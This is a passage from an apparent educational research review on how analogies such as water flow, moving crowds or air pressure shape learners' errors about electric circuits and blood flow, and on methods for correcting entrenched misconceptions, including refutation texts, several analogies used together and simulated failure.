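These predictions come from Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory. According to the theory, people who use an analogy carry over relationships such as "more pressure, more flow", especially those that belong to a connected system. So the choice of analogy should affect which problems a person gets right, even if it doesn't change the total score.

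Gentner and Gentner describe one person who pictured electric current as water and wrongly predicted that parallel resistors would reduce it. When the experimenter suggested thinking about a crowd instead, the same person quickly saw that two gates would let twice as many people through. This is good evidence that the person was reasoning with the analogy and not just borrowing its words. But the mistake disappeared as soon as the analogy changed, so it looks more like the shifting explanations of diSessa's student J than a hardened misconception.

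### What people predicted with the analogy they already used

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physical science worked through a booklet. For each of the four larger circuits, they circled whether the current would be greater than, equal to or less than the current in the basic circuit. They then said whether they had been thinking about flowing fluid, moving objects or something else.

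Gentner and Gentner analysed the answers of only 15 students, who had thought throughout about either fluid (seven students) or moving objects (eight). The fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse, as the theory predicted.

They report this crossover as statistically significant, F(1,13) = 4.53, p < .05. F compares the size of an effect with the variation between people, and the numbers in brackets reflect the number of groups and students. With these numbers, F has to reach 4.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the result just misses. The p-value is about 5.3%, which is very close to 5%, but calling the result significant is slightly too strong.

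A bigger problem is that Gentner and Gentner left out 21 of the 36 students, including everyone who changed analogy between problems, and did not report their results. If most people switch analogies or use none, the results from the remaining students overstate how much an analogy guides ordinary reasoning.

The way students were selected also favoured the prediction. Students in the fluid group had to answer two questions about water tanks correctly to be included, but the moving-objects group had no similar test. People who understand tanks may be better at reasoning about batteries, whichever analogy they use. Students named their analogy after answering the circuit questions, so some may have chosen the one that best fitted their answers.

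### What happened when researchers taught the analogy

The second experiment avoided some of these problems by teaching people an analogy. The 18 students knew little or nothing about electronics. All of them learned Ohm's law and read a one-page description of a circuit. Seven were taught to think of the battery as a loudspeaker urging a crowd of mice through gates, six as a water pump, and five as a water tank.

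They did two kinds of task. In one they said whether the current or voltage would be greater, equal or less than in the basic circuit, and in the other they marked the amount on a scale. These are the main results for the parallel circuits:

| | Mice | Pump | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors: current is greater or equal (comparison) | 93% | 58% | 70% |
| Parallel resistors: current is greater (scale) | 71% | 50% | 40% |
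| Parallel batteries: voltage is the same (comparison) | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage is the same (scale) | 86% | 33% | 20% |

Gentner and Gentner predicted that the mice would help with parallel resistors. The first row supports this, since the mice group did significantly better than the two water groups combined (63%). But that row includes answers of "equal", when the current is actually greater. The second row includes only the right answer. The mice group did better there too, but the difference could easily be chance. The mice group also did significantly better when asked about the voltage across parallel resistors.

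The prediction for batteries failed. The tank group was predicted to do best on parallel batteries, but the mice group did better on both tasks, and significantly better on the scale.

Gentner and Gentner found that many of the students did not understand how water behaves. The tank group got only 35% right when asked how water would flow from combined tanks. Gray and Holyoak say that learners must first understand why the source of an analogy behaves as it does, and many of these students didn't. The failed prediction is therefore compatible with the theory, because people can't carry over a relationship they don't know.

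This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the mice group. Those students got 32% right on the equivalent questions about mice, yet they did best on parallel batteries. The two sets of questions aren't exactly comparable, since one was about flow and the other about voltage. Still, it is hard to see how an analogy they understood so poorly could have given them the right answer. With only 18 people and many comparisons, a few odd results are likely.

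The experiment therefore modestly supports the claim that an analogy affects which errors people make, more so for resistors than for batteries. Gentner and Gentner acknowledge that a page of reading may have been too little to make people adopt a new picture of electric current.

### Errors that need no analogy

The most familiar error about circuits is the belief that a bulb uses up current, so less leaves than enters. In the basic circuit above, 2 amperes enter the resistor and 2 amperes leave it. The battery supplies energy, which the resistor turns into heat, but the current is the same throughout. In the second experiment, two of the five people in the tank group recognised this on the scale task, and nobody in the other groups did.

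People make the same mistake about water as about electric current, so the analogy evidently failed to correct a misconception they already had, rather than creating one. In later interviews, Gentner and Gentner found that even college-educated people thought the flow of water is strong at the source, weakens along the pipe and drops sharply at a narrow section. Many also combined speed, pressure and rate of flow into a single idea of strength, and did the same with voltage and current.

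People have plenty of everyday reasons to think current gets used up. Batteries go flat, and households pay for the electricity they consume. The belief that one wire is enough to light a bulb, which came up in the brain-imaging study of circuits, is harder to trace. Plumbing could encourage it, because a kitchen tap needs only one supply pipe. But a child could also get the idea from a lamp, which seems to have only one cord.

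Leibfarth, Trautwein and colleagues (2025) note in *Interviewstudie zu Modellen einfacher Stromkreise* that misconceptions such as current being used up remain widespread after lessons on circuits. In the physics course described in *Investigating Student Understanding of Quantum Mechanics*, fewer than 15% of students could correctly rank the brightness of five identical bulbs after studying circuits. Leibfarth and colleagues also cite German research from 1983 in which learners had much the same difficulties with a closed water circuit as with an electric one.

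Students may not use analogies very often either. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 800 student responses. One task was to explain a graph of the energy between two atoms in language a second grader could follow. The students seldom used an analogy unprompted, although AI-generated explanations did. If this is also true of circuits, students' own analogies can't explain most of their errors. This evidence is indirect, though, because the graph was about atoms and a student might think of an analogy without writing it down.

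Studies of people who work with electricity suggest that early pictures of it can change. For *Mental models of electricity* (1999), Borges and Gilbert interviewed Brazilian students, teachers, engineers and people who handle electricity in their daily work. The participants predicted what a circuit would do, watched it and explained the result. Their answers fell into four models of current, which people may move through as they learn more. *Images of electricity* found that many experts think of current as a field, not as particles moving along a wire.

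This counts against the idea that a first analogy fixes a person's understanding for life. But the studies compared different people, and those who never moved beyond their first understanding may have been less likely to become engineers. Neither study compared people who had learned through different analogies.

### Experiments with and without an analogy

The clearest evidence that analogies can cause errors comes from children. *Instructional Analogies and Conceptual Misrepresentations* (Zook and Di Vesta, 1991) studied 193 third-graders. Those who learned through an analogy made more wrong inferences based on irrelevant relationships and surface features than those who were unaware of the analogy. *Effects of Instructional and Learner Variables on Children's Analogically Based Misrepresentations* (Zook, 1993) found the same kind of error in 96 third- and sixth-graders, compared with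 a control group of 17.

These experiments are stronger evidence that analogies cause errors than the medical interviews are, because they had a comparison group. But the question partly guaranteed the result, since a child who has never heard that a cell is like a kitchen can't wrongly conclude that cells have ovens. The analogy added errors of its own, but the children without it may have made other mistakes or had no idea what to say.

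Stating an analogy's limits helped in some cases. Zook and Di Vesta found fewer errors of one type when they explained the principles governing both the target and the part of the source that conflicted with it. Explaining only the target or only the source may not be enough. A teacher who says "arteries aren't really like pipes" tells a student much less than one who explains why only resistance matters in a rigid pipe and what changes when the walls stretch.

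Analogies also prevent errors. *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* (Donnelly and McDaniel, 1993) reports four experiments comparing people who learned a scientific concept through an analogy with people who read a literal explanation. The analogy group did worse on questions about basic details but better on questions that required an inference. This pattern was especially strong among people who knew little science.

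This makes it harder for a teacher to decide whether to use an analogy. A student who learns about impedance from a literal explanation may remember the definition better than one who learns from an analogy, but have more trouble working out what would happen in a new case. An analogy could therefore cause some of a student's errors and still leave the student with fewer errors overall. Spiro and colleagues accept that analogies are valuable for introducing unfamiliar concepts, and would combine several rather than give them up.

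### Courses that replace water with air

The largest trial of a different analogy for circuits took place in schools around Frankfurt in 2015 and 2016. The physics education researchers Jan-Philipp Burde and Thomas Wilhelm designed a course that compares the electrons in a wire to a gas. The battery pumps electrons out of the wire on one side and into the wire on the other. The side with more electrons has a high "electric pressure" and the other side has a low one. Voltage is the difference between the two pressures, and it drives the current as a difference in air pressure drives a draught.

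Burde and Wilhelm (2017), in *Ergebnisse einer empirischen Studie zum Elektronengasmodell*, chose air because pupils already have useful intuitions about it. They have felt air rush out of a bicycle tyre, and they can blow through a folded scarf to feel resistance. Water pressure is harder to picture, because water looks the same at high and low pressure. The design draws on diSessa's idea that teachers should build on small intuitions pupils already have.

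The gas analogy is also a simplification, since the electrons that carry the current don't bunch up like this. Real wires have small differences in charge at their surfaces and at the boundaries between materials, and the course averages these into a single density for each stretch of wire.

The trial compared 433 pupils who took the new course with 357 who had ordinary lessons. All were in the seventh or eighth grade, and none had studied circuits in school before. Both groups had about 24 lessons. The test had 26 questions, and pupils earned a mark on each only if they chose both the right answer and the right reason.

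| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-pressure course | 6.3 | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary lessons | 5.1 | 8.6 | 3.5 |

The pupils on the new course started ahead, so Burde and Wilhelm also compared matched groups. They removed high scorers from the new-course group and low scorers from the other until both averaged 5.6 beforehand. The new-course group then gained 7.0 and the other 3.2. Matching probably exaggerates the difference a little, because pupils who score unusually high or low by luck tend to move back towards their group's average on the next test. Here that would raise the new-course group's average and lower the other's. But the gap was large even without matching.

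Eight of the 11 misconceptions the test measured were significantly less common after the new course, including the idea that current gets used up. The other three showed no significant difference. A later paper, *Teaching electric circuits with a focus on potential differences* (Burde and Wilhelm, 2020), reports an overall effect of 0.94 standard deviations, which is large for a school course.

The trial is strong evidence for the course as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the analogy. Pupils were not randomly assigned to the courses, and the 25 teachers may have differed in skill or enthusiasm. The new course also made voltage the main idea, whereas ordinary lessons usually concentrate on current. Pupils might have done just as well with another analogy that emphasized voltage.

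There are two reasons to take that possibility seriously. First, Leibfarth and colleagues point out that the gas model probably doesn't show clearly that current isn't used up, yet that error still became less common. A better grasp of voltage may have corrected it instead. Second, *3D-Printable Height Models for DC Circuits* (2018) describes a promising course that represents voltage as height instead of pressure, so that electrons run downhill through a circuit. Its results also suggested a better understanding of voltage, though the researchers still planned a long-term study.

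Few researchers have compared two analogies directly. Leibfarth and colleagues interviewed 14 pupils aged 12 and 13. They taught half of them with the gas analogy and half with a waterfall analogy, in which a screw lifts water to the top and the water turns a wheel on the way down. Most pupils accepted both explanations. The gas group had slightly more trouble restating the introduction in their own words, perhaps because a screw and a water wheel are more familiar than the symbols in a circuit diagram.

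The waterfall analogy may lead pupils to think that a battery always supplies the same current, because a river delivers the same amount of water each second whatever stands in its way. In the circuit above, they would then expect 2 amperes to split between the two parallel resistors, with 1 ampere in each. The correct total is 4 amperes. But the Leiden medical students who thought that closing a vessel leaves the total flow unchanged made the same assumption without having been taught the waterfall analogy. The analogy may encourage this error in people who were already inclined to make it.

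Work on the air-pressure course continues. Six German and Austrian universities have formed a consortium to teach circuits through everyday situations, according to the University of Tübingen's *Newly developed curriculum improves students understanding of electric circuits in schools*.

### How much of the error comes from the analogy

On the stricter count in the second Gentner experiment, six of the 11 people taught the water analogy got the current through parallel resistors wrong, compared with two of the seven taught the mice analogy. If those rates were accurate, changing the analogy would remove almost half of the errors on this problem. But the groups were so small that the difference may be due to chance, and the researchers chose the problem because they expected people taught the mice analogy to do better on it.

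The German trial gives a lower figure for a wider range of problems. In the matched comparison, pupils got 13.4 of the 26 questions wrong after the air-pressure course and 17.2 after ordinary lessons, a reduction of 22%. Some of this reduction must be due to the course's greater emphasis on voltage, and some may be due to the teachers, so the change of analogy alone probably removed less than a fifth of the errors. This is only a guess, because the ordinary classes didn't all use the same analogy.

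For circuits, the analogy seems to have a moderate effect on which mistakes people make and a smaller effect on how many. The most common mistakes, that current gets used up and that more obstacles always mean less flow, occur with water, with blood and with no analogy. They are more likely to come from intuitions that people apply to anything that flows than from the analogy itself. An analogy can make a particular intuition more or less likely to come to mind, which would explain why the crowd analogy helped the person who had made a mistake with pipes.

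The cause of the medical errors is harder to judge. Few people have an intuition about impedance before medical school, so teaching must influence these errors more than it influences the belief that current gets used up. Students also treated stretchiness as resistance, an error specific enough to suggest that the plumbing analogy played a part. But without a comparison group, nobody can say whether the analogy, the formula or the difficulty of the concept mattered most.

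A medical school could test whether the pipe analogy causes the error by teaching blood flow to three groups of students. One group would learn it by analogy to rigid pipes, another by analogy to a rubber hose attached to a pulsing pump, and the third without an analogy. All three would use the same formula and then read the same full account of impedance. A month later, a teacher would ask them how a stiff but wide artery affects the heart. If the pipe group answered in terms of resistance much more often than the others, the analogy would be a cause. If all three groups did so equally often, replacing the analogy would not reduce the error.

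## Can later teaching correct a simplified model?

A better analogy helps only people who haven't yet learned the worse one. Most students who picture arteries as rigid pipes have already been taught to, so schools also need a way to change that picture. Giving students the correct explanation isn't always enough. Of the 28 medical students, 18 blamed heart failure on overstretching even though their main textbook explained it correctly.

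Accounts of misconceptions differ on what a correction will achieve. If an early model hardens into a network of beliefs, correcting one belief should do little. If people rely on loose intuitions, they may answer correctly in the lesson but incorrectly when the question changes. If people keep their old ideas alongside new ones, a correction should improve their answers but may need repeating. Those who defend teaching a simple model first have the most reason to expect ordinary good teaching to correct it, provided students get enough practice with the complete subject.

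### How people explain away a correction

In 1994, Feltovich, Coulson, Spiro and Adami gave the name "knowledge shields" to the arguments people use to explain away evidence against what they believe. Klein and Baxter's *Cognitive Transformation Theory* (2006) describes a 1997 chapter in which the Illinois group gave paediatric cardiologists "garden path" cases, which lead people towards one answer early on and then present evidence against it. The cardiologists used knowledge shields to discount that evidence. According to *Cognitive Rigidity*, a page on the medical education website LITFL, the group had described more than 20 kinds of knowledge shield by 2001.

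Clark Chinn and William Brewer drew up a similar list in 1993 from the way scientists and science students treat awkward data. Suppose a student who believes the overstretching account reads that the fibres of a failing heart never reach the lengths at which their filaments stop overlapping. These invented replies show how each of Chinn and Brewer's strategies could protect the belief:

| Strategy | What the student might think |
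|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | "I already understand heart failure, so I can skip this part" |
| Find fault with it | "They probably measured the fibres badly" |
| Decide that it doesn't apply | "That's about fibres in a laboratory, not about patients" |
| Put it off | "We'll probably cover that next year" |
| Reinterpret it | "So the fibres must stretch right up to the limit" |
| Make a small change to the theory | "The collagen stops overstretching at first, but it gives way when the heart fails" |

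The last reply is the hardest for a teacher to answer because it is partly true. The collagen mesh does change in many failing hearts, so the student has learned some real physiology and used it to keep the wrong explanation.

Reinterpretation can happen without the student noticing any conflict. When an interviewer asked a student called Heather to explain the seasons, she correctly mentioned direct and indirect sunlight, but thought that indirect light bounced off points in space before it reached the Earth. The interviewer showed her diagrams of what the terms mean. Heather then said that indirect light caused winter, but still thought that it bounced.

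It can be reasonable to keep a belief after seeing evidence against it. LITFL points out that people would probably understand less if they dropped their mental models at the first anomaly. Suppose a student is 95% sure of an explanation and then reads a result that is three times as likely if the explanation is wrong. The odds in its favour fall from 19:1 to 19:3, so the student should still be 86% sure. A second independent result of the same strength should reduce this to 68%, and a third to 41%. A student who explains away each result separately goes back to 95% every time, and never notices that the results together make the explanation more likely to be wrong than right.

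Klein and Baxter argue that experience makes this worse, because a more sophisticated model gives people more ways to explain away what doesn't fit. They conclude that experts find it harder than novices to learn new material. The evidence from cardiologists shows that specialists use knowledge shields, but not that they use them more than students do. In the Hamburg study, some intuitive errors became less common with training and others more common, which is not what we'd expect if experience simply made errors harder to correct.

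Klein and Baxter also write that students need feedback to correct a wrong model, but they interpret the feedback using that model. A medical student who believes that overstretching causes heart failure may well see an X-ray of an enlarged, failing heart as further evidence for that belief.

### Isolated errors and connected ones

Some errors are much easier to correct than others. Chi (2013), in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge*, distinguishes learners whose knowledge is incomplete from learners whose ideas conflict with the lesson. Teachers can help the first group by supplying what is missing, but the second group has to give up ideas they already hold.

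Even where there is a conflict, the wrong idea may not be connected to much else. Hendrick, in *Well-Organised Misunderstanding*, gives Chi's example of someone who believes the heart puts oxygen into the blood. A teacher can usually correct this by saying the lungs do it. The person doesn't have to change their idea of what a heart or a lung is, and has little reason to defend the old belief.

The overstretching account has much more support. It lets students use a theory they have worked hard to learn, which Spiro and colleagues compare to looking for chances to use a newly learned word. Calling the heart a muscle also encourages students to assume that it works like a leg muscle. When so many things seem to point to the same conclusion, a student may take their agreement as evidence.

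Feltovich and colleagues add that errors exist at different levels. A mistaken belief about one organ may rest on a general assumption about the world, such as the idea that a whole behaves like the sum of its parts. Correcting the belief leaves the assumption in place, and the assumption can produce a similar error about another organ.

### Warnings about an analogy's limits

The easiest remedy is to tell people where an analogy stops being accurate. In *Unified vs. Tailored Analogies*, Shute and Catrambone summarize a six-step teaching method by Shawn Glynn that includes this. The teacher introduces the new concept, reminds students of the familiar one, identifies the relevant features of both, matches them up, says where the analogy breaks down, and draws conclusions.

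Spiro and colleagues suspect that even a very detailed warning of this kind would not be enough. In their experience, students remember the central comparison and gradually forget the caveats. They give no figures, and they did not compare students who had heard a warning with students who had not. A warning might have prevented many errors but not all, and researchers who interviewed only students who still made errors would not have seen the benefit.

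The experiment with third-graders in the previous section suggests that the content of a warning matters, since explaining the conflicting principles on both sides of the analogy reduced one type of error. Research on false news reports supports the same idea in adults. People often keep using a withdrawn claim in their reasoning even when they remember that it was withdrawn. In 2010, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested whether warnings reduce this effect, using a story in which a later message withdrew an earlier claim. A general warning that facts are not always properly checked did little. A specific warning, which explained how withdrawn claims continue to influence people, reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Adding another explanation of the event to the specific warning reduced the effect further, though some influence remained.

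A claim in a news story is much simpler than a model of the circulation, and the readers had believed it only briefly. The experiments may therefore overstate how well a warning would work on a student who has used the pipe analogy for a year. They do suggest that a teacher could improve the warning by explaining how arteries differ from pipes and adding that people who think of pipes tend to look only for narrowing.

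### Texts that name the error and refute it

A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong and then explains the correct account, whereas an ordinary textbook gives only the correct account. For heart failure, a refutation text might begin: "Many people think a failing heart is weak because its fibres have been stretched too far. This is wrong. The fibres do not reach those lengths, and the muscle is weak because its activation has failed." The conflict between the two explanations is then hard to miss, which makes it harder for the reader to do what Heather did and absorb the new facts into the old model.

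Refutation texts are the remedy with the most experiments behind them. In 2022, Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons between refutation texts and other learning conditions, with 3,869 people in total. The refutation groups scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical reader of a refutation text would do better than about 66% of the comparison group. The effect was fairly consistent across the settings they examined.

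That is a useful gain from a few extra sentences, but it is not a cure. An average can rise because many people improve slightly or because a few give up the misconception completely. Some readers probably never held the misconception, and for them the text was just a clearer lesson. In a 2021 review, Zengilowski and colleagues also criticized the research for confounds, meaning differences between the groups other than the refutation. For example, a text with a refutation may be longer or repeat the correct idea more often.

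Corrections can also fade. In 2017, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky asked people how strongly they believed various statements, then confirmed the true ones and corrected the myths. They asked again immediately or up to three weeks later. Detailed explanations produced longer-lasting changes than brief ones. Over one week, people kept their belief in the confirmed facts better than their disbelief in the corrected myths, but this difference was gone at three weeks. Adults over 65 were worse at remembering that the myths were false.

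These findings fit the view that an old idea remains alongside the new one. If the correction fades faster than the idea it corrected, a person will gradually return to the old answer. But ordinary forgetting could produce the same result, because someone who never had a strong intuition about a myth can still forget what an experimenter said about it.

The myths were mostly isolated claims, but overstretching may rest on four beliefs that support one another, as the Illinois group claims. If so, the text should refute all four and explain how each one makes the others seem plausible. If the group is wrong, and students make up the explanation when someone asks, a short refutation of the conclusion might work just as well.

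Some of the better evidence on medical students comes from a related method in which they argue about their answers. In 2019, Versteeg and colleagues randomly assigned first-year medical students either to discuss physiology questions with a classmate or to explain the answers to themselves. Scores rose by 35% after discussion and by 23% after self-explanation. Many students who had started with a wrong answer improved even when their partner had also been wrong. This suggests that they already had the knowledge they needed but had not put it together, as diSessa's account would predict. The researchers measured the gains soon after the discussions, so the students may not have kept them.

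### Training in the right kind of process

Chi's explanation of why current is hard to understand suggests a different remedy. If learners think of current as a substance, teachers should show them what the right kind of process looks like before the lesson on circuits.

In 2006, James Slotta and Chi tested this on undergraduates. One group used a computer lesson about emergent processes, in which a large-scale pattern arises from many small interactions with nothing directing it. For example, ink spreads through water because its particles move and collide at random, not because they are trying to reach the clear part. The control group did a computer task that didn't cover such processes. Both groups then studied the same text on electricity. The trained students' explanations and answers to qualitative problems showed a deeper understanding of current than the control group's.

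The training was not about electricity, so the students could not have learned the answers from it. The result therefore supports Chi's claim that the category was part of the difficulty. But these students were beginners, and the training came before the lesson, so the experiment is better evidence about preventing an error than about changing the mind of someone who has reasoned with the wrong category for years.

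There is also reason to doubt that treating current as a substance is always harmful. In 2010, Gupta, Hammer and Redish argued that physicists themselves switch between categories, speaking of current as something that flows when this helps and as a process when it doesn't. Two studies in earlier sections also suggest that substance models can help, since lessons about moving particles and about an electron gas both reduced some errors. These learners may have needed a better idea of what the substance does, and some sense of when to stop thinking of current as a substance.

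Category training also has a limited range. It would probably do little for the overstretching account, which Chi's theory doesn't explain well.

### Several analogies for one muscle

Spiro and colleagues propose correcting an analogy with more analogies. The teacher starts with a helpful comparison, identifies what it omits or gets wrong, and adds another that is accurate on those points. Their main example is how a muscle fibre produces force:

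| Picture | What it gets right | What it omits or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms pull back and forth | All the arms pull together, and the boat moves in one direction |
| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The arms pull towards the middle | Oars slip through water, so they don't draw in anything solid |
| A turnbuckle | Solid parts move inwards without getting shorter, up to a limit | It has no arms, and says little about how far the fibre can lengthen |
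| Woven finger cuffs | The fibre gets thinner as it stretches, and can stretch only so far | It says nothing about what is inside the casing |
| A galley ship | Someone chooses which rowers pull on each stroke | It doesn't explain how the orders travel or where the rowers get their energy |
| A single rower, seen close up | A living body takes in energy and uses it up | The group treat this as a promising idea rather than a finished analogy |

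A turnbuckle is a metal sleeve with a threaded rod screwed into each end. Turning the sleeve draws both rods inwards, so the device gets shorter although the sleeve and rods stay the same length. The actin and myosin filaments also keep their length as the muscle shortens. The turnbuckle stops when the rods can go in no further, which illustrates the limit on shortening better than the analogy of a rowing crew whose oars get tangled.

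Finger cuffs are a toy tube woven in a double spiral. When a child puts a finger into each end and pulls, the tube narrows and tightens until it can't stretch any further. The casing around a muscle fibre has a similar double spiral, so it limits how far the fibre can stretch. At that limit, pulling harder would break the fibre before it got longer.

The last two corrections, the finger cuffs and the galley, address the most important parts of the overstretching account. A student who remembers the cuffs has a reason to doubt that the fibres of a living heart could stretch until their filaments barely overlap. The galley offers a different explanation for the heart's weakness, because a ship with a full crew still moves slowly if only a few of them are rowing. Earlier evidence on warnings suggests that a correction works better when it supplies an alternative explanation, as these analogies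 do.

Sometimes the new analogy should replace the old one completely. The group suggest comparing a failing heart to a dying car battery instead of a saggy balloon. Both describe something that has become weak, but the battery draws attention to a loss of energy rather than to stretching.

Most of the muscle pictures have to stay, however, because each correctly shows something the others leave out. To make the pictures manageable, Spiro and colleagues designed a combined image that keeps them all in the background, on a screen or in the student's mind, and brings the relevant ones forward. A question about long fibres would bring up the finger cuffs with the two rowing crews drawn over them, and one about short fibres would bring up the turnbuckle. The teacher might colour one crew red and the other blue so that students notice which way each pulls. The group compare the combined image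 to a face, which people see as a whole but can also examine feature by feature.

The combined image has a weakness that the group don't fully resolve. To choose the right picture, the student has to know whether the question is about stretching, shortening or activation. The students who explained heart failure by overstretching had chosen the wrong aspect of the muscle, and six pictures might have given them more ways to choose wrongly. The extra pictures can also introduce errors. For example, a turnbuckle has to be turned by somebody outside it, which could wrongly suggest that something outside a muscle fibre turns the filaments.

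Six pictures might also be too many for people who can work with only two or three new, interacting items at once. Spiro and colleagues reply that the pictures are familiar and arrive one at a time, so the student understands most of the concept by the last one. They report that novices managed well when the group tried the method informally. They had not completed formal tests in 1988, and they partly support the method by inviting readers to notice how much they have learned from the pictures. But readers of a research report on analogies are not typical students, and the group warns elsewhere against trusting the feeling of understanding.

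A second description can help even if it isn't an analogy. Feltovich and colleagues note that students usually think about what impedes blood flow, which leads them to resistance, and suggest also asking where the heart's energy goes. Some of it goes into speeding up the blood and stretching the vessel walls, so the question draws attention to the two effects that the pipe analogy leaves out.

### Evidence that comparing examples helps

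Researchers have tested parts of this proposal in other subjects. White and Frederiksen's group reported in 1999 that high school students who saw how three models of electricity fit together did better than those who didn't. Shute and Catrambone summarize five experiments, published by Catrambone and Keith Holyoak in 1989, on how people apply a solution from one problem to another. People generally did this better when they had seen several examples, when the instructions told them exactly what to compare, and when they had solved more problems themselves. These results support using more than one picture, but they also suggest that just showing students the pictures would not be enough.

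Shute and Catrambone designed their own experiment on teaching three kinds of average: the mean, the median (the middle value) and the mode (the most common value). One group would learn all three through a seesaw analogy. A second would use the seesaw for the mean, a folded strip of paper for the median, and hanging buckets of balls for the mode. A third would have the same lessons without analogies.

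The seesaw suits the mean very well because a board with boxes placed at the data values balances when the pivot is at the mean. In Shute and Catrambone's illustration, the mean is 5.5, the median is 6 and the mode is 8. A real seesaw would tip with the pivot at 6 or 8, but the computer would show it balancing there when the lesson reached the median and the mode. Shute and Catrambone thought this mismatch might help students tell the three averages apart. It could also teach them something false about seesaws, or leave them thinking that the median and mode are balance points.

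They expected the separate analogies to work better, but published the design before they had any results. Even a clear result would bear only indirectly on the muscle example, because they planned to compare one analogy with three separate ones across three concepts, whereas Spiro and colleagues want several analogies used together for the same concept.

That difference also separates the Illinois group from Allan Collins and Dedre Gentner, who studied how people explain evaporation. Collins and Gentner looked for the best analogy for each stage, such as what happens in the water or in the air. Their approach is easier for the learner, who needs only one analogy at a time. Spiro and colleagues reply that in a complicated subject even a single stage usually needs more than one.

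### Revisiting cases from many angles

Cognitive flexibility theory applies the same idea to whole subjects. Spiro and colleagues describe teaching as "criss-crossing" a subject, so that learners return to the same cases several times for different reasons. In the late 1980s they began building computer programs for this, called cognitive flexibility hypertexts.

One of them taught the indirect approach, a military strategy that avoids attacking an enemy's main strength head-on. The program divided battles, including Chancellorsville in the American Civil War, into short scenes, each with background, a list of the themes it illustrated and a comment on how each theme applied there. Learners could also search for all the scenes that combined particular themes. A learner might study a scene first as an example of surprise and later as an example of risk, and find that surprise worked differently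 in another battle. A textbook with one chapter on surprise and another on risk would make this harder to see.

In their 1992 report, Spiro and colleagues describe two kinds of comparison. In one, some learners studied material that followed the theory while others studied the same content in a conventional order. In the other, some learners used a hypertext while others saw the same content in a more traditional computer program. In both, the learners taught according to the theory were better at transfer, or applying what they had learned to new situations.

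Jacobson and Spiro published a fuller experiment in 1995, using a hypertext about the effects of technology on society. The control group remembered more facts, but the hypertext group did better on transfer. This result makes it less likely that the hypertext group was simply more able or more motivated, since it should then have remembered more facts too. A teacher who tested only factual recall would have chosen the program that was worse for applying knowledge. The two reports should not count as fully independent support, because Jacobson worked on both and the researchers tested programs they had designed.

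Later work on hypertext was less encouraging. In 2000, Niederhauser and colleagues studied undergraduates reading a hypertext about theories of learning. It included links for comparing one theory with another, the kind of criss-crossing Spiro's group recommends. Students who used these links more tended to learn less. The researchers thought that moving back and forth had overloaded them. But the students chose how much to use the links, so those who were already confused may have used them more. A 2007 review by DeStefano and LeFevre found that the extra decisions hypertext requires often make reading harder.

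These results show a practical limit to the theory but don't refute it, because the theory is about giving advanced learners in ill-structured subjects guidance as well as links. An undergraduate new to a subject may need a fixed path through it, while someone who knows the basics can gain more from seeing the same case in several ways. Cognitive load theorists describe a similar pattern, the expertise reversal effect.

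*Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention* (Hoffman and Feltovich, 2010), a report to the US Air Force, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of research on training. Harder initial learning can make people more flexible later, and practising on varied and mixed problems makes a skill easier to transfer. The report also repeats the claim that early simplifications can leave serious misunderstandings. It warns that most principles of good training depend on the circumstances. Because Feltovich co-wrote the report, it isn't an independent check on the Illinois theory.

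These transfer experiments show that people can learn a new subject more flexibly from varied cases, but none was mainly a test of correction. A medical student who already has a fixed idea about heart failure could interpret every new case as another overstretched heart. To find out whether the method corrects errors, researchers would need to identify people with a particular misconception before the course, then count how many still had it some months afterward.

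### Making the old model fail

Klein and Baxter think people have to lose confidence in a model before they will replace it. They describe a two-day programme that Lia DiBello and colleagues designed for business managers. On the first day, the managers ran a simulation of their own company that was built to make them fail in the same ways they were failing at work. On the second day, they tried again and could develop a different approach. John Schmitt designed paper-and-pencil exercises for the US Marine Corps with a similar purpose, giving Marines tactical problems that they could not solve with their usual ways of thinking.

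A simulation addresses knowledge shields more directly than a text does. A manager can decide that a lecture doesn't apply to their company, but has more trouble dismissing a simulation of that company after doing badly in it. The simulation also helps with the circular problem of feedback, because even someone whose model is wrong can see that they failed. The participants were experienced people doing their own jobs, so they resemble the medical students more than schoolchildren do.

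Klein and Baxter offer these programmes as examples of unlearning in use, but say they knew of no explicit research on unlearning in individuals. Someone who fails in a simulation could also explain away the failure by blaming the simulation. People who repeat a simulation usually do better the second time just from practice, so a trainer would have to test them on a different problem, preferably weeks later, to know whether their model had changed. Klein and Baxter cite research by Richard Schmidt and Gabriele Wulf showing that constant feedback from an instructor can speed up learning during training but weaken performance afterwards, because learners don't practise looking for feedback themselves.

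LITFL lists several ways to make people doubt a model that take less effort, drawn from a 2011 book by Klein. They include asking what evidence would change your mind, keeping track of how much contrary evidence has built up, and bringing in a colleague who hasn't yet formed a view. In another exercise, people predict what will happen, assume the prediction turned out wrong, and think of other explanations for the same facts. A student who holds the overstretching account might assume that the fibres turned out to be a normal length and ask what else could make the heart weak. A student who knows about activation has a good chance of thinking of it then, since many students in the heart-failure study could describe it when asked.

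### Which remedies researchers have tried on advanced learners

The remedies with the best numbers have mostly been tried on people unlike the medical students:

| Remedy | Advanced or experienced learners | Beginners and general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Medical students, without a comparison group | Third-graders learning from an analogy, and adults reading news stories |
| Refutation texts | A small part of the evidence | Most of the evidence |
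| Discussion with a classmate | First-year medical students, in a randomized trial | Not covered here |
| Category training | Not the group in the 2006 experiment | Undergraduates learning about current |
| Several analogies together | Proposed for medical students | Novices, informally |
| Cognitive flexibility hypertexts | Designed for advanced learning | Students in short experiments |
| Simulated failure | Business managers and Marines, without a reported comparison | Not covered here |

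For an isolated error, a teacher can reasonably start by stating and refuting it, since this takes little effort and usually helps. For an error with as much support as overstretching, the choice of remedy depends more on theory. The most promising approach is probably for the teacher to name the wrong explanation, provide a correct one that explains the same facts, and have students use it on several different patients. Each of these remedies has some evidence behind it, but from different people and subjects, so the combination could do better or worse than its parts.

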